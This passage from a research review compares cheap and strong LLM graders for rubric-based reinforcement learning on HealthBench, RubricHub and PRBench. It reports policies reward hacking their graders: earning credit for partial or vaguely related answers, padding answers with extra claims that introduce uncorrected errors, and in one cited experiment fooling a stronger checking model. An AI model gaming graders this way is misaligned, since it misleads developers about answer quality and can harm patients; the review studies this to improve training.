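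| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The errors here are shares of all verdicts, so the three figures for each field add up to about 100%.

Most of these criteria were not met. The panel gave the untrained policy about 25% of the available points in medicine and 30% in science. If the shares of criteria met were similar, a program that always returned "not met" would agree with the panel about 75% of the time in medicine and 70% in science. The weak grader's agreement was only 6 to 8 percentage points higher than this program's. Its kappa works out to about 0.56 in medicine and 0.50 in science, compared with roughly 0.8 for the strong grader in both.

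A verdict that three models agree with can still be wrong, so Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the models with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. This comparison used different rubrics and older answers, from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo.

| Macro F1 against experts, out of 100 | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b (strong) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
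| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| All three panel members combined | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The strong grader matched the experts as well as the panel members did, so when it disagrees with the panel, it isn't clear which is right. Combining the three members' verdicts didn't improve agreement with the experts, probably because the members make many of the same errors. Each member agreed with the other two on 95–97% of the RubricHub verdicts, which corresponds to a macro F1 of about 95 at these rates of "met". That is much higher than their agreement with the experts, although the two tests used different answers.

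The weak grader's agreement with the experts was only about four points lower than the strong grader's in medicine and less than six points lower in science. Someone choosing a grader from this table might well have picked the cheaper one.

### The exploitation rate

During training, the grader marks more and more criteria as met. Some of these gains are real, and some come from grading errors. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects, weighted by points:

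$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i \in N} w_i u_i}{\sum_{i \in N} w_i}$$

$N$ is the set of criteria that the training grader has newly marked as met over a stretch of training, $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $u_i$ is 1 if all three panel members mark it "not met" and 0 otherwise. Suppose a policy gains credit for three criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and the panel unanimously rejects only the first. The exploitation rate is $5/10 = 50\%$. If one member had accepted that criterion, the rate would be zero.

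The last row of this table has the measured exploitation rates. The middle row is calculated from the agreement figures and the estimated shares of criteria met.

| | Medicine, weak | Medicine, strong | Science, weak | Science, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that differed from the panel's before training | 17.1% | 7.9% | 24.2% | 7.9% |
| Credited criteria that the panel rejected before training | 36% | 18% | 44% | 17% |
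| Exploitation rate during training | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21% | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two-thirds of the new credit was for criteria that every panel member said the answers didn't meet. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the run with 14B and 32B versions of the model. These larger models earned more points from the panel, but a similar share of their new credit was false, rising from about 39% to about 64% in both.

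The rate may have risen partly because the policy ran out of real improvements, which would leave a larger share of errors among the new credits. But in the weak medical run, the panel's score for the policy rose from 24.6% to 37.9% by step 250 and then slipped to 36.0% by step 450, while the training grader's score kept climbing until near the end. If the policy had only run out of real improvements, both scores would have leveled off.

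Mahmoud and colleagues regard their rates as a conservative lower bound on what human experts would find. Counting only unanimous rejections makes the measure cautious, but the panel may still reject criteria that experts would accept, which would raise the rate. The measure also misses exploitation if a policy learns to fool the strong grader in a way that fools the panel too. This happened in an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, where policies trained against graders that reason before answering learned to fool the stronger model meant to check them.

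### Why an error rate measured before training is too low

The weak medical grader's 17.1% error rate understates how often it gave credit wrongly, because it is an average over all verdicts, and most of those were easy "not met" verdicts. Out of 100 criteria, the panel accepted about 25. The weak grader rejected 6.8 of these and accepted 10.3 that the panel had rejected, so it accepted 28.5 in total. More than a third of the criteria it accepted were therefore wrongly credited before training started.

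Training then changes which answers the grader scores. Suppose one answer in 50 contains a vague phrase that the grader wrongly accepts. The phrase would barely affect the error rate measured on those answers, but after a few hundred updates it might appear in most answers. The grader's error rate would then be much higher, even though the grader itself hadn't changed.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) measured this effect on grade-school math problems with known answers, so the result doesn't depend on a panel of models. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The graders saw each problem and solution, but not the correct answer, and judged whether the solution was right. Wang set each grader's threshold so that the grader accepted 80% of the correct solutions at the start.

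Across 12 pairings of a policy with a grader, the graders accepted 16% to 56% of wrong solutions before training and 47% to 99% late in training. In the most accurate pairing, the rate rose from 16% to 47%. The grader in that pairing, a 7B model, accepted a solution that was correct until the last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

The policies learned very little math. No pairing's average accuracy on new problems rose by more than 3.7 points, and one pairing's fell from 33% to 2%. When Wang rewarded the larger policy for actually correct answers, it gained 5.4 points, so it could have improved with a better reward. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with that reward.

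These graders had to work out the answer themselves, so the same rise may not happen with a rubric that states the required facts. Still, developers usually choose a grader by testing it on a fixed set of answers. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) did this too in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, and they acknowledge that this test doesn't capture errors that arise as the policy changes.

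### Scores on HealthBench

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested both medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. Neither policy had trained on HealthBench's rubrics, and the grader was GPT-4.1, which wasn't on the panel.

| Training step | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 50 | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 300 | 28.2% | 31.7% |
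| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 400 | 28.0% | 31.3% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

For the first 50 steps, the choice of grader made no difference. By step 200, the run trained against the weak grader had gained almost 90% as much as the run trained against the strong one. The weak run then lost about a fifth of its gain, while the strong run improved a little more and held steady. The weak grader was therefore useful early on, and most of the damage came from training on it for too long.

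No run was repeated, so some of the 1.5-point decline could be chance, though every later checkpoint in the weak run scored below the one at step 200. Chance is less likely to explain the 3.9-point gap at the end.

A developer who used the training grader for the final test could miss the problem. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another with DeepSeek-V3.1. When GPT-4o-mini graded their HealthBench answers, the policies scored 33.9% and 33.8%, respectively. When GLM-5.3-Flash, from a different model family, graded the same answers, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini scored 30.8% and the other scored 33.2%.

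#### Knowing when to stop

A panel of three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper sign that training had stopped helping. They show the policy the rubric, have it write an answer, and compute how probable the policy finds that answer with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to produce such answers without seeing the rubric. When it stops shrinking, further training with that grader probably isn't improving the answers.

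This relies on the policy performing much better when it can see the rubric, and it did. The panel gave the untrained model 75% in medicine when it had the rubric, and no trained checkpoint reached that score without the rubric.

In the weak medical runs, using the measure to choose a checkpoint gave the same choice as the panel's scores for the 7B and 14B policies, and a checkpoint 75 steps too early for the 32B policy. The panel score would have been at most 0.13 points below the best available, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points below if the checkpoint with the highest training reward had been chosen. Because the measure doesn't check the rubric itself, a developer can't use it to tell whether the rubric is rewarding the wrong things.

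### Three kinds of error

The policies exploited three kinds of error. The examples below apply a real RubricHub criterion to invented answers. The criterion requires an answer to say that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy, leading to hemodilution (diluted blood).

| Kind of error | Share of exploited errors | An answer that the grader might wrongly accept |
|---|---|---|
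| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass." (It doesn't mention hemodilution.) |
| Inferring content that isn't stated | 34.6% | "Hemodilution is normal in pregnancy." (A reader who knows the cause can fill it in, but the answer doesn't give it.) |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | "The body makes more blood during pregnancy." (This is related, but it's a different claim.) |

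The most common error is giving credit to an answer that satisfies only part of a criterion. The grading prompt already copies HealthBench's rule that an answer must satisfy every part, so a more explicit instruction may not help a weak grader much. Splitting compound criteria looks more promising.

The first group also includes lists that are too brief, as when a criterion requires three explained examples and the grader accepts three bare names. The second includes recommendations that lack the reason the criterion requires. In all these cases, the policy gets credit for mentioning a subject without saying everything it should. A policy could exploit this by briefly mentioning as many relevant subjects as possible. That would fit the growth in answer length. Medical answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak grader and 2.8 times as long with the strong one, while science answers became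 2.4 and 1.6 times as long.

The mix of errors was similar for both graders. The strong grader seems to make the same kinds of mistakes as the weak one, only less often, so clearer criteria should help with either.

The exact percentages are less certain because models did all the sorting. GPT-5.4 read each criterion along with the graders' explanations and wrote a sentence about what had gone wrong, and a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, grouped the sentences. GPT-5.4 was also on the panel, so it was explaining errors that it had helped to identify. The groups also overlap. For example, the second answer in the table could also be classed as satisfying only part of a compound criterion.

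### When the verdicts are right but the rubric is incomplete

The three criteria in the ibuprofen case from the first section cover seeing a doctor, warning signs and the choice of a replacement painkiller. Even a perfect grader would give a score of 1 to an answer that met the first two, recommended paracetamol and gave ten times the safe dose, because no criterion mentions the dose.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in the medical run with the strong grader. They had the three panel models compare answers from the final policy and the original model on 500 questions, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel models preferred the final policy on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

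The models also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric:

| Quality | Original model | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

This is probably because the rubrics mostly reward answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria, and criteria of this kind made up 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that check for errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%. During training, the share of points earned on the first group rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share on the second fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

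A rubric like this usually favors longer answers. Suppose an extra sentence has a 20% chance of meeting a three-point criterion and a 20% chance of containing a medical error that no criterion covers. The sentence adds 0.6 points on average and never lowers the score. The policy's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Longer answers also contained more false claims, mostly because they made more claims overall. The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with how much of the rubric an answer met.

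Training against the strong grader reduced the loss of quality but didn't prevent it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak grader and 0.31 with the strong one. Even in science with the strong grader, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

#### How far to trust the comparison without a rubric

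The result shows that the panel models reach different conclusions with and without a rubric. It doesn't show that physicians would prefer the original model, because no physicians compared these answers. The instructions for the comparison without a rubric also weren't neutral. They told the models to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Those two kinds of answer closely resemble the trained policy's and the original model's, so the instructions may have strengthened the preference for the original, though many physicians would agree with them.

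On HealthBench questions the decline was much smaller, from 4.64 to 4.41 overall, perhaps because answers grew less, to 1.7 times their original length. Mahmoud and colleagues say the weaker effects are consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, where criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carry 22.5% of the weight. But those rubrics can't explain the smaller drop, because the policy never trained on them and the models that gave these ratings didn't see them. Testing whether balanced rubrics help would require training a policy on them.

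#### Inserting errors on purpose

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested the rubrics more directly, without training. They took medical answers written by OpenAI's o3 and had another model insert a single clinical error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction. Then they scored both versions with the benchmark's rubric. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the HealthBench pairs and judged in 80.3% of reviews that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

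The original and the damaged copy most often tied. On HealthBench, the probability that the original scored higher was 0.599, counting ties as half, so it won only about 20 percentage points more often than it lost. On HealthBench Professional, whose rubrics average about two criteria per question, the result was close to chance.

Either the graders or the rubrics could have caused these failures. When Farrow and colleagues regraded 2,039 of the pairs with two other models, ties were still the most common result, so the choice of grader doesn't explain most of the failures. The rubrics caught an error more often when a criterion stated the fact it had changed. They often caught advice to wait when a patient needed care, an error physicians can anticipate when they write a rubric. They rarely caught wrong doses, because an answer can get a dose wrong in too many ways to list.

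Adding a criterion for each type of error helped with some types. One criterion caught 90.6% of fabricated evidence, but it also flagged real studies as fabricated, especially those published after the grader's training data ended. Farrow and colleagues then tried searching for evidence on each claim in 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties. This flagged the inserted error in about 78% of cases. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers, but some of those flags may have been correct, since nobody had checked the original answers for errors.

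## Training with cheap and expensive graders: a comparison on HealthBench and PRBench

Mahmoud and colleagues compared two graders of very different quality. Developers more often have to choose among graders that are all reasonably good, some of which cost hundreds of times as much as others. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (September 2026), Plesner and colleagues at the data company Handshake AI and ETH Zurich tested how much this choice matters. They trained Qwen3 models with twelve graders on the medical rubrics of HealthBench and the legal and finance rubrics of PRBench.

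### Choosing the graders and the reference

They began by screening 52 models as graders of Qwen3-8B's answers to hard HealthBench questions, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the reference. Agreement ranged from 51% to 95.5%. The highest figure came from Opus itself, grading three criteria per call with less reasoning. The screening covered only about 110 criteria, so an agreement of 80% has a margin of error of more than 7 points. Many candidates scored between 78% and 87%, which is too close to rank them reliably.

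The twelve graders chosen for training ranged from good to very poor. To measure their agreement more carefully, Plesner and colleagues compared each grader with three reference models (Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) on up to 454 HealthBench criteria and averaged the three agreement rates. The reference models agreed with one another on 84% to 91% of verdicts. Gemma 4 31B, the most accurate of the twelve graders, agreed with them 86% of the time.

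The same three models scored the trained policies, so a mistake they share would affect both the agreement figures and the results. In the only human check, two people with expertise in rubric data reviewed 50 of Opus's verdicts and found no errors, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. HealthBench's physicians disagreed on more than a fifth of cases, so the reviewers may have asked only whether each verdict was defensible, which is an easier test than grading independently.

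### Results on HealthBench

Plesner and colleagues trained policies of three sizes for 100 steps of GRPO. F1 in this table covers only the "met" verdicts, so it isn't macro F1. A grader that always returned "met" would have an F1 of about 0.57. The first four columns of figures cover a mix of hard and ordinary questions, and the last covers only hard questions.

| Grader | F1 | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy | 8B policy, hard |
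|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.79 | 0.43 | – | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.46 | – | – | 0.32 |
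| Ministral 14B | 0.70 | 0.41 | – | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Mistral 4 Small | 0.60 | 0.38 | – | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| No training | – | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the reference more closely than Grok 4.20 did, but the 8B policy trained with GPT-OSS-20B as the grader scored 0.37, while the one trained with Grok scored 0.46. Gemma 4 26B cost about a tenth as much as Grok in the screening, and the policy trained with it scored 0.45.

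Grok's published agreement figures are identical on the mixed and hard sets, so one row may be a copy of the other. The comparison doesn't depend on this, because GPT-OSS-20B also had the higher F1 and the weaker policy on the hard set.

Most of the 9-point gap between these two policies comes from 40 ordinary questions, which carry 8/13 of the weight in the mixed score. The published scores imply that the GPT-OSS-20B policy got about 0.43 on those questions and the Grok policy about 0.55. If the difference between two policies has a standard deviation of 0.25 across questions, the difference in their mixed scores has a standard error of about 0.026. The choice of questions is then unlikely to explain a 9-point gap, but it could explain most of the smaller gaps in the table. Plesner and colleagues ran no controlled repeats, so they can't separate the effect of a grader from luck in training.

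Agreement was somewhat predictive of the 8B policy's score. Without Qwen3-8B, the correlation between F1 and that score is 0.82 on the hard set and 0.58 on the mixed set. Including Qwen3-8B lowers these to 0.27 and 0.15, so the strength of the relationship depends heavily on whether this one failed grader is counted. In the paper's own analysis, which also leaves out Qwen3-8B, raw agreement accounted for about 65% of the variation associated with the choice of grader, F1 for about 47%, and how consistently a grader repeated its own verdicts for almost none.

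#### Two graders that harmed training

LFM2 24B was close to useless as a grader. Its published error rates imply a $J$ of about 0.08, where 0 is no better than chance. The 8B policy still improved a little when trained with it, but the smaller policies got much worse. The 1.7B policy's answers shrank from about 800 tokens (word fragments) to about one.

Qwen3-8B's result is harder to explain. On the hard set its F1 was 0.76, the same as Gemma 4 26B's, and its $J$ was about 0.55. Yet when it graded its own answers in training, the policy's score fell from 0.16 to 0.08. Self-preference can't be the whole explanation, because the 4B and 1.7B policies also ended below their baselines.

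Missing verdicts are one possible cause. In the screening, Qwen3-8B failed to return a verdict on 8.2% of criteria, the highest rate of the twelve graders. If it failed more often on long answers, and the training code counted a missing verdict as "not met", the policy would have learned to keep its answers short. That would fit the training logs, in which answers grew slowly or hardly at all. Plesner and colleagues consider the cause unresolved.

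Training with a fairly accurate grader could still make a policy worse. Using GPT-OSS-20B as the grader improved the 4B and 1.7B policies on hard questions but left both slightly below their baselines on the mixed set.

### Results on PRBench

On PRBench, where only the 8B policy was trained, training with most graders led to nearly the same scores. Six of the eight finance policies scored 0.45 or 0.46, up from 0.23 before training. Six of the seven legal policies scored between 0.40 and 0.43, up from 0.30.

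GPT-OSS-120B did worse, with 0.38 in finance and 0.37 in law, despite agreeing well with the reference. The limit on answer length may be responsible. PRBench answers grew during training from about 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit, and by the end the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of them, depending on the run. GPT-OSS-120B's finance run had the highest share.

*Judging the Judges* shows that such a limit can matter a lot. When answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, a policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.208 on a HealthBench sample, below the untrained model's 0.266. With a limit of 8,192 tokens and a larger set of questions, it scored 0.322, above the untrained model's 0.257. PRBench's low scores for GPT-OSS-120B may therefore be due more to long answers than to wrong verdicts.

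### How much a cheap grader saves

Plesner and colleagues highlight two low-cost ways to choose a grader. One is to always use Gemma 4 26B. The other is to use the cheapest grader that agrees with the reference at least 80% of the time, or the cheapest overall if none does, which usually means GPT-OSS-20B. The averages below cover the 8B policies on all three benchmarks.

| | Gemma 4 26B | Cheapest with 80% agreement |
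|---|---|---|
| Average gap to the best policy | 1.0 points | 2.7 points |
| Share of the possible improvement achieved | 95% | 82% |
| Saving in grading cost | 98.8% | 99.7% |

The second choice did much worse on HealthBench's mixed set, where it lost 6.2 points and achieved only 46% of the possible improvement. The scores in the HealthBench table imply a larger loss of about 9 points for GPT-OSS-20B, perhaps because the averages leave out graders without a cost estimate.

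Grading 1,000 HealthBench answers cost $133.20 with Opus, $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $0.08 with GPT-OSS-20B. At those rates, grading the 96,000 answers in a full training run would cost about $12,800, $43 and $8. Opus graded one criterion per call and used about four times as many tokens as Gemma, but most of the saving comes from Gemma's lower price per token.

These savings are relative to the reference models, but nobody trained a policy with those, so it is unknown whether Opus would have produced a better policy than any of the twelve graders. Gemma costs about 90% less than Grok, the most expensive grader that completed a run.

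The 1.0-point gap is also optimistic, because Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing how well its policies did. When they tried other selection rules on the same results, choosing the grader with the highest product of F1 and rank correlation left an average gap of 2.4 points, while choosing the cheapest grader without checking its agreement left 2.8. Measuring agreement narrowed the gap by just 0.4 points because the cheapest grader happened to be decent. With another list of graders, choosing the cheapest could mean picking a poor one like LFM2.

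### Why agreement may not predict training results

F1 counts every criterion equally, but the reward weights them differently, so a mistake on one heavily weighted criterion can affect the reward more than several mistakes on minor ones.

GRPO also uses only the score differences among answers to the same prompt, so the effect of a grading error depends on which answers it affects. For example, suppose two graders score the same four answers on five equally weighted criteria. Grader X wrongly marks one criterion "not met" for all four answers. Grader Y's only mistakes are crediting answer D with two criteria it doesn't meet.

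| | Criteria met | Grader X | Grader Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| F1 | – | 0.80 | 0.92 |

Grader X makes twice as many errors as Grader Y, but its errors lower every answer's reward by the same amount, so they still lead to exactly the right update. Grader Y has the higher F1 but rewards the worst answer as much as the best, which trains the policy to treat them as equally good.

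A grader can also give GRPO scores that differ too little to learn from. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B policy on science questions with several small graders. Four of these were probes, simple classifiers that predict a verdict from a model's internal activations. GPT-4o supplied the reference verdicts and scored the final policies.

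| Grader | Macro F1 on fixed answers | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 4B probe | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 8B probe | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| 8B model writing its verdicts | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The 8B probe had the best agreement but produced the weakest policy. Xie and colleagues found that the larger probes gave the policy's answers more rewards near the end of the scale, so rewards varied less within each group. They offer this as a possible explanation but didn't test it separately. The agreement figures may also be slightly off for the probes used in training, because those were fitted on fewer labels.

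Finally, agreement measured on fixed answers can become outdated as the policy changes, which happened in Wang's math experiments. Plesner and colleagues measured HealthBench agreement on answers from Qwen3-8B, so their figures may not apply to the smaller policies even at the start of training. On PRBench, answers more than doubled in length as training progressed.

The study doesn't show which of these explanations applies to which grader. Some of the mismatches between agreement and training results may also be due to chance, since each result is essentially one run scored on at most 140 questions.

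### Comparing the results with the Scale AI runs

Mahmoud and colleagues found that a weak grader gave a growing share of false credit and that its policy eventually lost ground on HealthBench. That seems to conflict with the idea that a cheap grader is good enough, but the experiments differed in several ways:

| | Scale AI | Handshake AI and ETH Zurich |
|---|---|---|
| Graders | One weak, one strong | Twelve, mostly fairly good |
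| Training rubrics | Written by models | Written by experts |
| Reference | Three frontier models combined | Three frontier models, averaged |
| Main policy | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
| Training steps | About 475 | 100 on HealthBench, 50 on PRBench |
| Outcomes | False credit, rubric scores, and quality without a rubric | Rubric scores |

Much of the conflict disappears once we distinguish cheap graders from weak ones. The Scale AI team's strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, is one of the inexpensive models in the newer study. GPT-OSS-20B would also have counted as strong, because it had 90% agreement with the Scale AI panel in both fields.

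GPT-4o-mini, the weak grader, wasn't among the twelve, but GPT-OSS-120B, which both studies used, gives a rough idea of where it would have ranked. GPT-OSS-120B's kappa was about 0.80 in the Scale AI medical test and works out to about 0.63 on the hard HealthBench set. If GPT-4o-mini's kappa of 0.56 dropped by the same amount, it would be 0.39, between Ministral 14B (0.44) and Qwen3-Next-80B (0.32). The 8B policies trained with those two scored 2 to 4 points below the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B. In the Scale AI runs, the weak grader's policy ended 3.9 points behind. The two studies therefore seem to agree fairly well on how much a weak grader lowers a policy's score.

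Plesner and colleagues stopped training on HealthBench at step 100, so they could have missed a decline like the one in the Scale AI study. There, the weak grader's policy didn't start to decline until after step 200, and the gap between the policies at step 100 was only 1.1 points. Both studies had used about 12,000 to 13,000 prompts by step 100, counting repeats.

It is unclear whether better agreement produces a better policy once graders are reasonably good. The Scale AI runs can't settle this because they compared only two graders, one of them much weaker. In their agreement figures for medicine, GPT-OSS-20B was less than 2 points behind GPT-OSS-120B, yet the 8B policies trained with these graders differed by 6 points on HealthBench's mixed set. In contrast, *QUBRIC* (2026), which presents a method for designing questions and rubrics together, reported policies of comparable quality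 whether the grader was a 32B model, a 235B model or a proprietary frontier model.

The studies also don't show whether the answers really improved. Plesner and colleagues didn't run a dedicated test for reward hacking or compare answers without using a rubric. In that kind of comparison, the Scale AI policies lost to the original model.

### Is a cheap grader good enough?

Some cheap graders are probably good enough for short training runs judged by rubric scores. Training with Gemma 4 26B or 31B worked about as well as training with any other grader tested. Gemma 4 31B also had the highest agreement with experts of the twelve graders on HealthBench, and it was both cheaper and more accurate than Grok.

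None of the twelve graders was both expensive and more accurate than Gemma 4 31B, so the study is a weak test of whether developers can trade accuracy for a lower price. Grok 4.20 was the grader in only one completed training run, with the 8B policy on HealthBench, and that policy had the highest mixed score.

The paper's subtitle claims more broadly that training "is robust to erroneous rewards". The results for two of the twelve graders contradict this, and Plesner and colleagues write that their averages don't mean that graders are interchangeable. Qwen3-8B looked acceptable on fixed answers, so a developer who relied on that test alone could have chosen it. A short trial run, scored by a different grader, would have exposed the problem before a full run.
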